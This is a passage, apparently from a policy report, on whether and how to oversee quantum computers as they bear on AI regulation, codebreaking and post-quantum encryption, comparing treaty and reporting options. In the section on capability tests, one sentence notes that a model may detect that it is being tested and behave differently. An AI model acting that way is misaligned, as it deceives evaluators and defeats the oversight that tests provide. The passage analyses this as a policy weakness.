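Physical qubits are easy to count, but the count is of little use to a regulator. Willow and Helios have about the same number, yet Willow is tens of thousands of times faster. Adding the error rate, as export law does, doesn't capture that difference in speed.

Logical qubits are closer to what a user gets, but their number depends on how many errors the operator will accept. Helios, for instance, can hold one very reliable logical qubit or several less reliable ones. A rule would have to specify an error rate, such as one in 10¹⁰, and whether a machine that discards faulty runs qualifies.

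In 2023 Microsoft proposed a measure that includes speed, called reliable quantum operations per second. It multiplies the number of logical qubits by the number of steps each can perform in a second, at a stated error rate. A superconducting machine with 1,399 logical qubits and a step of 170 microseconds would score about 8 million. An ion machine of the same size with a step of 10 milliseconds would score 140,000. If the gates ran one after another, the superconducting machine would finish one run of the factoring circuit in 1.4 days.

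This is probably the best of the hardware measures, and it would suit a rule about codebreaking, but it is much less useful for AI. A machine that scores 8 million could threaten most encryption and still be useless for training a neural network. An AI rule with a threshold low enough to catch dangerous codebreaking machines would mostly end up wrongly classifying chemistry laboratories as AI risks.

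Measuring the capability of the finished model avoids the conversion problem, and there are also reasons to do it that are unrelated to quantum computers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, including some of the most advanced. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single run. Since June, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵.

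This is a more immediate problem than quantum hardware for agreements that depend on checking computing power. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most such proposals. Another user replied that the statement covers most but not all of the year's Claude models, and that the strongest may well have used more.

Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Loss would work for a quantum-trained language model too, since it depends only on the model's predictions. But it doesn't measure what the later stages add. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan therefore wants to combine loss with capability scores, targeted safety tests and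 a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Capability tests also have weaknesses. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and a regulator can't test a model before it exists, whereas a FLOP estimate is available before training starts. Slaughter and May's article *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* quotes the Commission as calling training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the Commission still considers it the most suitable measure at present. For quantum machines, a duty to report planned AI training above a certain number of machine-hours could serve the same purpose without converting hours into FLOPs.

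### What an inspector could see

Large AI training runs are hard to hide. At the Commission's assumed rate, performing 10²⁶ FLOPs in three months takes about 26,000 H100s, which draw about 18 megawatts before cooling. AI chips are mass-produced by a few manufacturers and have published speeds, so an inspector can count them and calculate an upper limit on the computation they do.

The signs of a quantum computer depend on the hardware:

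| Type | Equipment on site | Other places with similar equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Refrigerators that reach about 0.01 K, microwave electronics, dense cabling | Low-temperature physics laboratories |
| Trapped ions | Vacuum chambers, very stable lasers, sometimes moderate cooling | Laboratories that build atomic clocks |
| Neutral atoms | Vacuum chambers, powerful lasers, sensitive cameras | Atomic physics laboratories |
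| Photonic | Optical chips, many single-photon detectors at a few kelvin, helium cooling plant | Optical communication laboratories, particle accelerators |

A superconducting machine with hundreds of thousands of qubits would need a lot of refrigeration. The coldest refrigerators use helium-3, a rare isotope that comes mostly from the decay of tritium made for nuclear weapons, so large orders would attract attention. A photonic machine with a million qubits would also need an industrial cooling plant. Machines that use ions or neutral atoms are easier to overlook. The IonQ machine that Knitter and colleagues measured draws about 5 kilowatts, less than an electric shower. If 10,000 atoms are really enough to attack some encryption, a machine that could do so might look like a university physics laboratory from outside.

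Supplier records would help inspectors find quantum computers, since few companies make the most specialised parts, but China now builds its own refrigerators for these machines. The small number of machines would help more. Most advanced quantum computers today are custom-built by well-known companies or institutes, so a government could list those on its territory much more easily than it could track millions of AI chips.

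An inspector cannot tell what a machine can do from its location, because better methods can improve its performance without any change to the hardware, as they did for Helios's logical qubits. The inspector could ask the operator to run a set of test circuits, but an operator who wanted to hide the machine's abilities could easily make it perform worse, so the test can show only that the machine is at least as good as its result.

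The classical computers that control the machine are a better source of evidence. In most designs, these computers schedule each gate as a pulse, so their records can show which circuits ran, when, and on how many qubits. The amount of decoding hardware roughly indicates how many logical qubits the machine can support. But an operator could falsify the records. Dean and Larsen consider simple logs too weak to verify a slowdown even for graphics processors, and estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Their estimate relies on knowing each chip's speed, which an inspector does not know for a quantum machine.

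### Computing without the operator's knowledge

Even accurate records would not reveal a customer's purpose if the customer used blind quantum computing. The best-known method, which Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published in 2009, lets someone with very simple quantum equipment use a remote quantum computer without disclosing the data, the algorithm or the result. The remote computer first links many qubits into a standard grid and then measures them one by one. The grid looks the same for every algorithm of a given size, and the measurement angles determine what the machine computes.

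1. The customer sends the qubits one at a time. The two amplitudes of each qubit have equal size, but the customer turns one of them by a secret angle, picked at random from the eight multiples of 45°.
2. The operator links the qubits into the grid.
3. For each qubit, the customer takes the angle that the algorithm requires, adds the secret angle, and then adds either 0° or 180° at random. The operator learns only the total and measures at that angle.
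4. The operator reports the outcome. The customer reverses it if the random addition was 180°, and uses it to work out later angles.

Suppose the algorithm requires 45°, the secret angle is 270° and the random addition is 180°. The total is 495°, which is the same as 135°. A different algorithm that requires 90° also gives 135° if the secret angle is 45° and nothing is added. Every total is equally likely whatever the algorithm requires, so the operator learns only the size of the grid and the length of the job. Customers can also mix in test rounds with known answers to catch an operator who cheats.

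Running a circuit blind makes the computation much larger. Fleur, Propp and Feld (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Blind Quantum Machine Learning*, wrote software that converts ordinary circuits into these grids. Their smallest example recommends one of two products, each described by two bits. The ordinary circuit needs six qubits. The blind version needs 750 qubits from the customer, 750 measurements and 900 two-qubit gates, although the operator can reuse qubits and so needs only 12 at a time. About three-quarters of the runs are valid, and two-thirds of those pick the better match. Fleur and colleagues tested this in simulation and propose it as an experiment.

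They also proved that the length of the grid grows at most in proportion to the number of qubits times the number of gates in the original circuit. For HHL on well-behaved equations, the running time still grows only as a power of log N, so running the algorithm blind does not remove an exponential advantage. In practice the overhead could be prohibitive. The FeMoco simulation, with its 1,459 logical qubits and 10⁹ gates, would take two days at 170 microseconds per gate. With constant factors set to one, the customer would have to send up to about 2 × 10¹⁵ qubits for a blind version, which would take 67 years at a million a second. More efficient grids might need far fewer, but the incoming qubits would also need protection from errors.

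Experiments are still tiny. In 2024 Peter Drmota and colleagues at Oxford connected a small trapped-ion computer to a customer's photon detector by optical fibre, and limited the information leaked to about 0.03 bits per qubit.

If blind computing becomes practical, cloud providers could still check who their customers are and report how long each job ran and how many logical qubits it used. They could not tell whether a job was training an AI model, simulating a drug or breaking a code. They could therefore comply with a duty to report large jobs, but not with a duty to report dangerous ones. Ordinary cloud providers that don't look inside customers' programs face a similar limit, but they can recognise a big training run by the number of chips it uses.

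A provider will know when it is hosting this kind of blind computation, because the customer needs a quantum connection to the machine. Governments could require a licence for such connections, or make customers disclose the job to an inspector. These rules would not cover another method, described by Urmila Mahadev in 2017, which lets a customer with only a classical computer send encrypted instructions over the ordinary internet. Its security depends on the learning-with-errors problem. This method would add even more work for the quantum computer, and the provider would have to recognise the encrypted job from the structure of its circuit.

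## Proposals for international oversight and the arguments over them

International inspectors visit nuclear plants but not quantum computers. A few legal and policy writers want international oversight of quantum computers too, and their proposals range from a non-binding UN resolution to a treaty with its own inspectorate. Other writers think quantum computers pose different dangers from AI and need narrower rules.

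### From a UN resolution to a treaty with inspectors

*Towards an Atomic Agency for Quantum-AI* (Kop, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. Mauritz Kop, who founded a centre for responsible quantum technology at Stanford, bases it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. His quantum treaty would restrict the spread of certain high-risk technologies and commit members to later limits on quantum-enabled weapons. In return, it would guarantee the right to peaceful research and help compliant countries obtain non-sensitive technology.

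Member states would declare their quantum activities to a new agency, and those with advanced programmes would have heavier duties. The agency would check the declarations by remote monitoring and, if the state agreed, by visits. It would report its findings to the members and the UN. The plan also covers quantum sensors, communication networks and autonomous weapons, so machine learning would probably be only a small part of the agency's work.

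Kop also proposes shared research centres like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. ITER's members include China, Russia and the United States, so rivals can run such a project together. A shared quantum computer would be easy to monitor, and scientists from countries without one could use it. It would not be cheap, since CERN costs more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

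The research centres might also work against the treaty. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and keep out of military work. A quantum centre with the same rules would publish better methods of error correction, which both chemists and code-breakers need. Kop wants to limit cooperation with China to fundamental, non-sensitive research, but he also wants the centres to help develop fault-tolerant computers, which could break encryption.

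He suggests starting with something easier: a non-binding UN declaration, common technical standards and American–Chinese cooperation in non-sensitive fields. Juljan Krause, a researcher at a University of California institute, made a similar proposal in *The UN Has Passed a Resolution to Make AI Safer* (2024). Krause asked the General Assembly to extend its March 2024 resolution on AI to quantum computing and communication. He argues that governments usually deal with threats to privacy and human rights only after companies have built and sold a technology. But the AI resolution isn't binding and covers only non-military systems. A quantum version with the same limits would leave out armed forces, which have some of the strongest reasons to want a code-breaking machine.

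### The case for narrower rules

*Why Quantum AI Won't Be Regulated Like Classical AI*, an essay from Stanford Law School (January 2026), argues that regulating quantum computers requires different priorities from regulating classical AI. Much of AI law arose from concern about unfair or unexplained decisions, such as those on jobs and loans, whereas quantum computers are more likely to be used to break codes and simulate molecules. The essay therefore recommends that rules for them focus on secure encryption, permits for high-risk uses and tests of whether the results are reliable. It describes simulating weapons as "likely decades away", if it ever becomes possible.

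This division reflects the uses people expect today. A bank might one day assess loan applications with a model that a quantum computer helped to train, and applicants would have the same claim to fair treatment as they do now. Existing AI rules could still cover that model because of how the bank uses it, regardless of the hardware it was trained on.

In *Why AI Regulation Won't Work for Quantum* (2025), technology lawyer Charlene Flick comes closest to saying that existing law is enough. She argues that quantum computers don't learn or change by themselves, that few organisations have one, and that the risk depends on who controls them and for what purpose. She calls dealing with that "the stuff of traditional regulation". She thinks the field currently needs public money and trained staff more than AI does, though she also favours international cooperation on best practices.

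The claim that quantum systems don't learn is true of the hardware, but variational circuits running on it do learn from data, and a quantum computer could help train a neural network. Existing law would still be enough if AI rules covered the resulting model, export law covered the machine and criminal law covered break-ins. AI law is the weak point because some of its thresholds are based only on the arithmetic that classical chips do.

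### Five claims behind separate oversight

Anyone who wants separate oversight because of AI has to defend five claims:

1. Quantum computers will make AI considerably more capable.
2. They will do so early enough for rules to make a difference.
3. Ordinary AI oversight would miss the effect.
4. Inspectors can monitor quantum facilities.
5. The benefit is worth the cost to science.

The chance that oversight would do any good depends on the first four claims. If each has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, oversight has about a 6% chance of being useful. It is then worthwhile only if it would prevent harm at least 16 times as large as its cost. A large enough danger could meet that test, so doubts about the individual claims aren't enough to rule out oversight.

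Krause writes that quantum computing could make AI "faster and better" by allowing more complex neural networks. Estimates of the computing resources required give little support for this, since known quantum training methods become worthwhile only for networks far larger than any that exist. The claim is better supported for AI that uses scientific data from quantum simulations, although the gain would probably be limited to fields such as chemistry. Even a narrow gain could be dangerous if it involved explosives or poisons, but regulating that use would address the danger more directly than inspecting every quantum computer.

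One argument for starting early is that international agreements take a long time. The IAEA opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Several companies promise fault-tolerant quantum computers between 2029 and 2033, so a treaty that took as long would come too late for the first ones. However, AI is improving so fast that governments will probably need effective rules for very capable models before quantum computers can contribute much. Early rules can also be wrong. Kop himself warns that the United States may be regulating quantum technology before anyone knows enough about its future.

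Quantum computing would leave a gap in AI laws that rely only on a threshold in FLOPs. But the EU can already classify a model by its capabilities, and other legislators could add quantum computing to their definitions. A model trained with quantum computing would usually run on classical chips, where regulators could test it like any other. The gap is therefore a good reason to amend AI rules, but a much weaker reason to set up a new institution.

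**Facilities that inspectors can monitor.** Few organisations own advanced quantum computers, and both Flick and the Stanford essay expect this to make enforcement easier. The essay also argues that audits are physically difficult, because measuring a quantum state changes it and destroys the evidence. This problem is less serious than it sounds, because classical computers normally hold the circuit and the measured results, and an inspector could ask the operator to run the circuit again.

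Undeclared quantum computers would be harder to oversee than declared ones. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, and a small ion or neutral-atom computer would be easier to hide than a uranium plant. Even at a declared site, blind quantum computing could hide a customer's purpose from the operator and the inspectors.

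The inspections themselves might be affordable. The IAEA spends very roughly €150 million a year on inspections and related checks of about 1,300 nuclear sites, or around €115,000 per site. At that rate, monitoring 100 quantum computers would cost about €12 million a year. Even ten times that amount would be about 5% of what the EU and its members have recently invested in quantum technology each year.

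The greater harm would come from delays, lost trade secrets and scientists choosing other fields. Kop expects governments and companies to resist letting inspectors into their laboratories, and concedes that broad or early restrictions could hold back useful research. His best reply is that a treaty might make science more open, because governments that trusted the inspections could relax export controls and let their researchers work together. It is uncertain whether they would, and he calls for economic models comparing the long-term costs of cooperation and fragmentation.

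### Code-breaking as a separate reason

A machine able to break RSA would be dangerous even if it never improved AI. In most encrypted connections, the two computers first agree on a secret key with a public-key method, such as one based on elliptic curves, and then use the key to encrypt the data with a faster cipher, such as AES. Shor's algorithm would break the older public-key methods. Grover search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit AES key, so the cipher would stay secure. But an eavesdropper who had recorded the whole connection could use Shor's algorithm to recover the key and then read everything.

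Matishak and Martin quote a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that such recording is already under way. Michele Mosca, who runs the annual survey on quantum threats, has a rule for judging the urgency. If data must stay secret for x years and replacing the encryption takes y years, a code-breaking machine that arrives within x + y years will expose some of the data. With ten years of secrecy and five years for the replacement, any machine built before late 2041 would expose some of it. The Metaculus median forecast for breaking modern encryption is 2040, which falls within that period.

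Quantum computers threaten AI developers as well as governments, hospitals and banks. A model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A thief who recorded the encrypted file in transit could use a quantum computer to decrypt it later if its key depended on RSA or elliptic curves. The thief would then have a trained model without doing any of the computation that counts toward AI thresholds. However, a model from 2026 will probably be far behind the best ones by the time anyone can decrypt it. Forged digital signatures may be a bigger danger. Someone with a working quantum computer could sign malicious software as if it came from a trusted supplier, and use it to steal a current model. Today, ordinary hacking and dishonest employees are easier ways to steal weights.

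The main remedy is post-quantum cryptography, meaning public-key methods that no known quantum algorithm can break in practice, such as ML-KEM. It protects new messages no matter who builds a quantum computer or where, whereas an inspection regime fails if a single capable state does not join or hides a computer. NIST advises organisations to begin with high-risk and critical systems. An American executive order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to adopt post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and gives government agencies until 2035 to finish. In Britain, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of internet traffic, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

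New encryption can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Only keeping code-breaking quantum computers away from whoever holds the recordings would help, and this is the best argument for controlling the hardware to prevent code-breaking. But intelligence agencies are the most likely to hold large archives of these recordings, and their governments would be the least willing to let inspectors see what their quantum computers do.

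Attacks on the new methods may also improve, as the lattice algorithm of November 2026 suggests. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that the ability to change algorithms quickly is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. An organisation that can replace ML-KEM in weeks is safer than one that needs another ten-year programme.

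### What the warnings of December 2026 were about

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed the call for faster migration after the United States warned on 2 December 2026 about encryption now in use. Despite the headline, the AI companies' discovery is probably not a quantum attack.

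The joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies links the discoveries to AI models' ability to solve hard mathematical problems and does not mention a new quantum algorithm. A separate NSA advisory lists the new threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which implies that the two are different. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum", according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

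The NSA's technical advice supports the same conclusion. The NSA suggests that systems that can't change yet could use larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Compared with 2,048-bit keys, these make the best known classical attack about 65,000 times harder, but a quantum attack needs only three or four times as many gates. The advice therefore makes much more sense as a defence against a classical attack. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the NSA already required keys of at least that length for sensitive systems.

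Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's research. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Martin reports that Whitehouse declined to say whether quantum computers were involved. The NCSC has also said that the lattice result does not threaten post-quantum encryption (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Outside experts see no evidence that AI has broken modern encryption but still advise moving quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

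If the attack is classical, inspecting quantum computers would not stop it. Post-quantum encryption probably would help, because it replaces the older public-key methods. The US government's next step also seems to concern AI research rather than quantum hardware. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who say the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography research in the AI industry and wants to see significant findings first. The sources also say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request.

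A first look could give the government time to protect important systems before criminals learn of a weakness. But breaking codes is also part of the NSA's job, so it would have a reason to keep some findings secret and exploit them. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Nuclear inspections work largely because every bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The IAEA treats about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as potentially enough for one bomb. Its inspectors can measure how much material enters and leaves a plant and investigate any shortfall. Quantum computing has no such material. Some quantum computers need helium-3, which is scarce, but those that use ions or neutral atoms don't.

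The step from civilian to hostile use is also much shorter for quantum computers than for nuclear fuel. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons usually contain about 90%. Further enrichment takes time and equipment, which gives inspectors a chance to notice it. Simulating the metal cluster FeMoco and factoring an RSA-2048 number take quantum computers of almost the same size, so a machine built for this kind of chemistry could start breaking encryption keys as soon as someone loaded a different program. An agency could forbid code-breaking, but it could not ban the machines capable of it without also banning those used for this chemistry.

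The harm also differs, because victims of code-breaking may never find out about it, unlike those of a nuclear explosion. But people can replace weak encryption in advance, while a city has no comparable protection against a bomb. Kop accepts that software, algorithms and data make a "weaponizable" quantum technology far harder to define than a nuclear one. The definition would be even harder for AI, since there is no particular number of qubits at which a quantum computer makes a neural network dangerous.

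Some parts of the comparison hold up better, since large quantum computers are expensive, few countries can build them, and the same research serves peaceful and military ends. The nuclear treaty also shows that governments may accept inspections in return for technology and assurances about their rivals. Kop would offer China a real part in designing the rules and better access to foreign markets. He also wants to limit weapons and their spread at the same time, because many states without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers never kept their side of the bargain. A quantum treaty could draw the same complaint if it let the leading countries keep their machines and restricted everyone else.

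The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a closer match, and a UN expert meeting in 2024 considered lessons from both it and the IAEA. Many poisonous chemicals have civilian uses, so the convention bans their use as weapons and allows legitimate production. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. A quantum treaty could likewise permit large machines but ban breaking other people's encryption. However, chemical inspectors can take samples and check how many tonnes a plant has produced, while quantum inspectors would have to rely mainly on computer records.

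### Comparing the options

Governments have options between doing nothing and creating an agency. In the table, "no new rules" means leaving current export and AI law unchanged. "Export controls alone" means relying on tighter export controls, for instance on remote access.

| Option | What it would catch | Main costs | Forecast that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Exports of listed hardware, and dangerous models that existing AI law reaches | Little now, but a late start if quantum computers advance faster than expected | Quantum computers contribute little to AI for decades |
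| A clause in AI agreements | AI training on quantum computers and private training data from them | Some negotiation and record-keeping | Even a small chance of useful quantum training while the agreement lasts |
| Reporting above a capability trigger | Declared machines large enough for code-breaking or difficult chemistry | Paperwork, and a register that foreign spies could target | Such machines arrive within about ten years |
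| Export controls alone | Machines, parts and know-how on their way to rivals | Lost sales, slower research and more self-reliance in China | Allies keep a lead of several years in essential parts |
| A dedicated agency | Banned uses and unreported upgrades at declared sites in member states | Inspections, exposed secrets and years of diplomacy | Quantum computers greatly increase AI's general abilities, and tests of the finished models can't reveal the danger |

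Waiting has some value, because rules written today would be designed for machines very different from the ones that may matter. For example, a limit based on the 2019 estimate of the physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 would already be more than twenty times too high. But waiting is also risky, because legislation is slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and a treaty would probably take longer.

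A clause in an AI agreement could avoid most of that delay. It might require developers to report any quantum computing they use for training or for private training data, and to apply the same capability tests to all models, whatever hardware produced them. Complying would take very little work at present, because leading developers train their models on classical chips. The clause would not address code-breaking, and a state could evade it by hiding the whole AI project, as it could with any other AI rule.

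A reporting rule would cover code-breaking as well. Operators might have to register any machine that could run 100 million reliable gates on at least 1,000 logical qubits. No machine comes close in 2026, so the rule would place almost no burden on operators for now. IBM's planned 2029 machine would fall below the threshold, but its planned 2033 machine would meet it. Governments could use the register to judge whether to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption, and it would show whether anyone was using large machines for AI. It would miss secret machines, and regulators would have to revise the threshold as methods improved.

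A precise trigger would also avoid confusion over the term "Q-Day". Kop uses it for the day quantum computers break today's encryption, while Krause uses it for the day they become better at solving real-world problems, which could be years earlier or later.

Export controls could be worthwhile if they allowed more time to adopt the new encryption. If a rival would otherwise have a code-breaking machine in 2033, a two-year delay would postpone that until 2035, the final deadline for American agencies to switch. The benefit disappears if the rival can make the parts itself or rent a machine abroad. Export controls also would not stop a government from misusing a machine built at home.

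The case for a dedicated agency depends on the most demanding forecast, because the agency would have to find dangers that cheaper measures missed. It would also need both the United States and China as members. If negotiations began in 2027 and took 12 years, inspectors would start work in 2039. Kop thinks a shock, such as the public breaking of widely used encryption, might lead rivals to agree sooner. Governments could prepare by agreeing on definitions and ways to test machines. They could decide whether to appoint inspectors once a register listed the existing machines and their uses.
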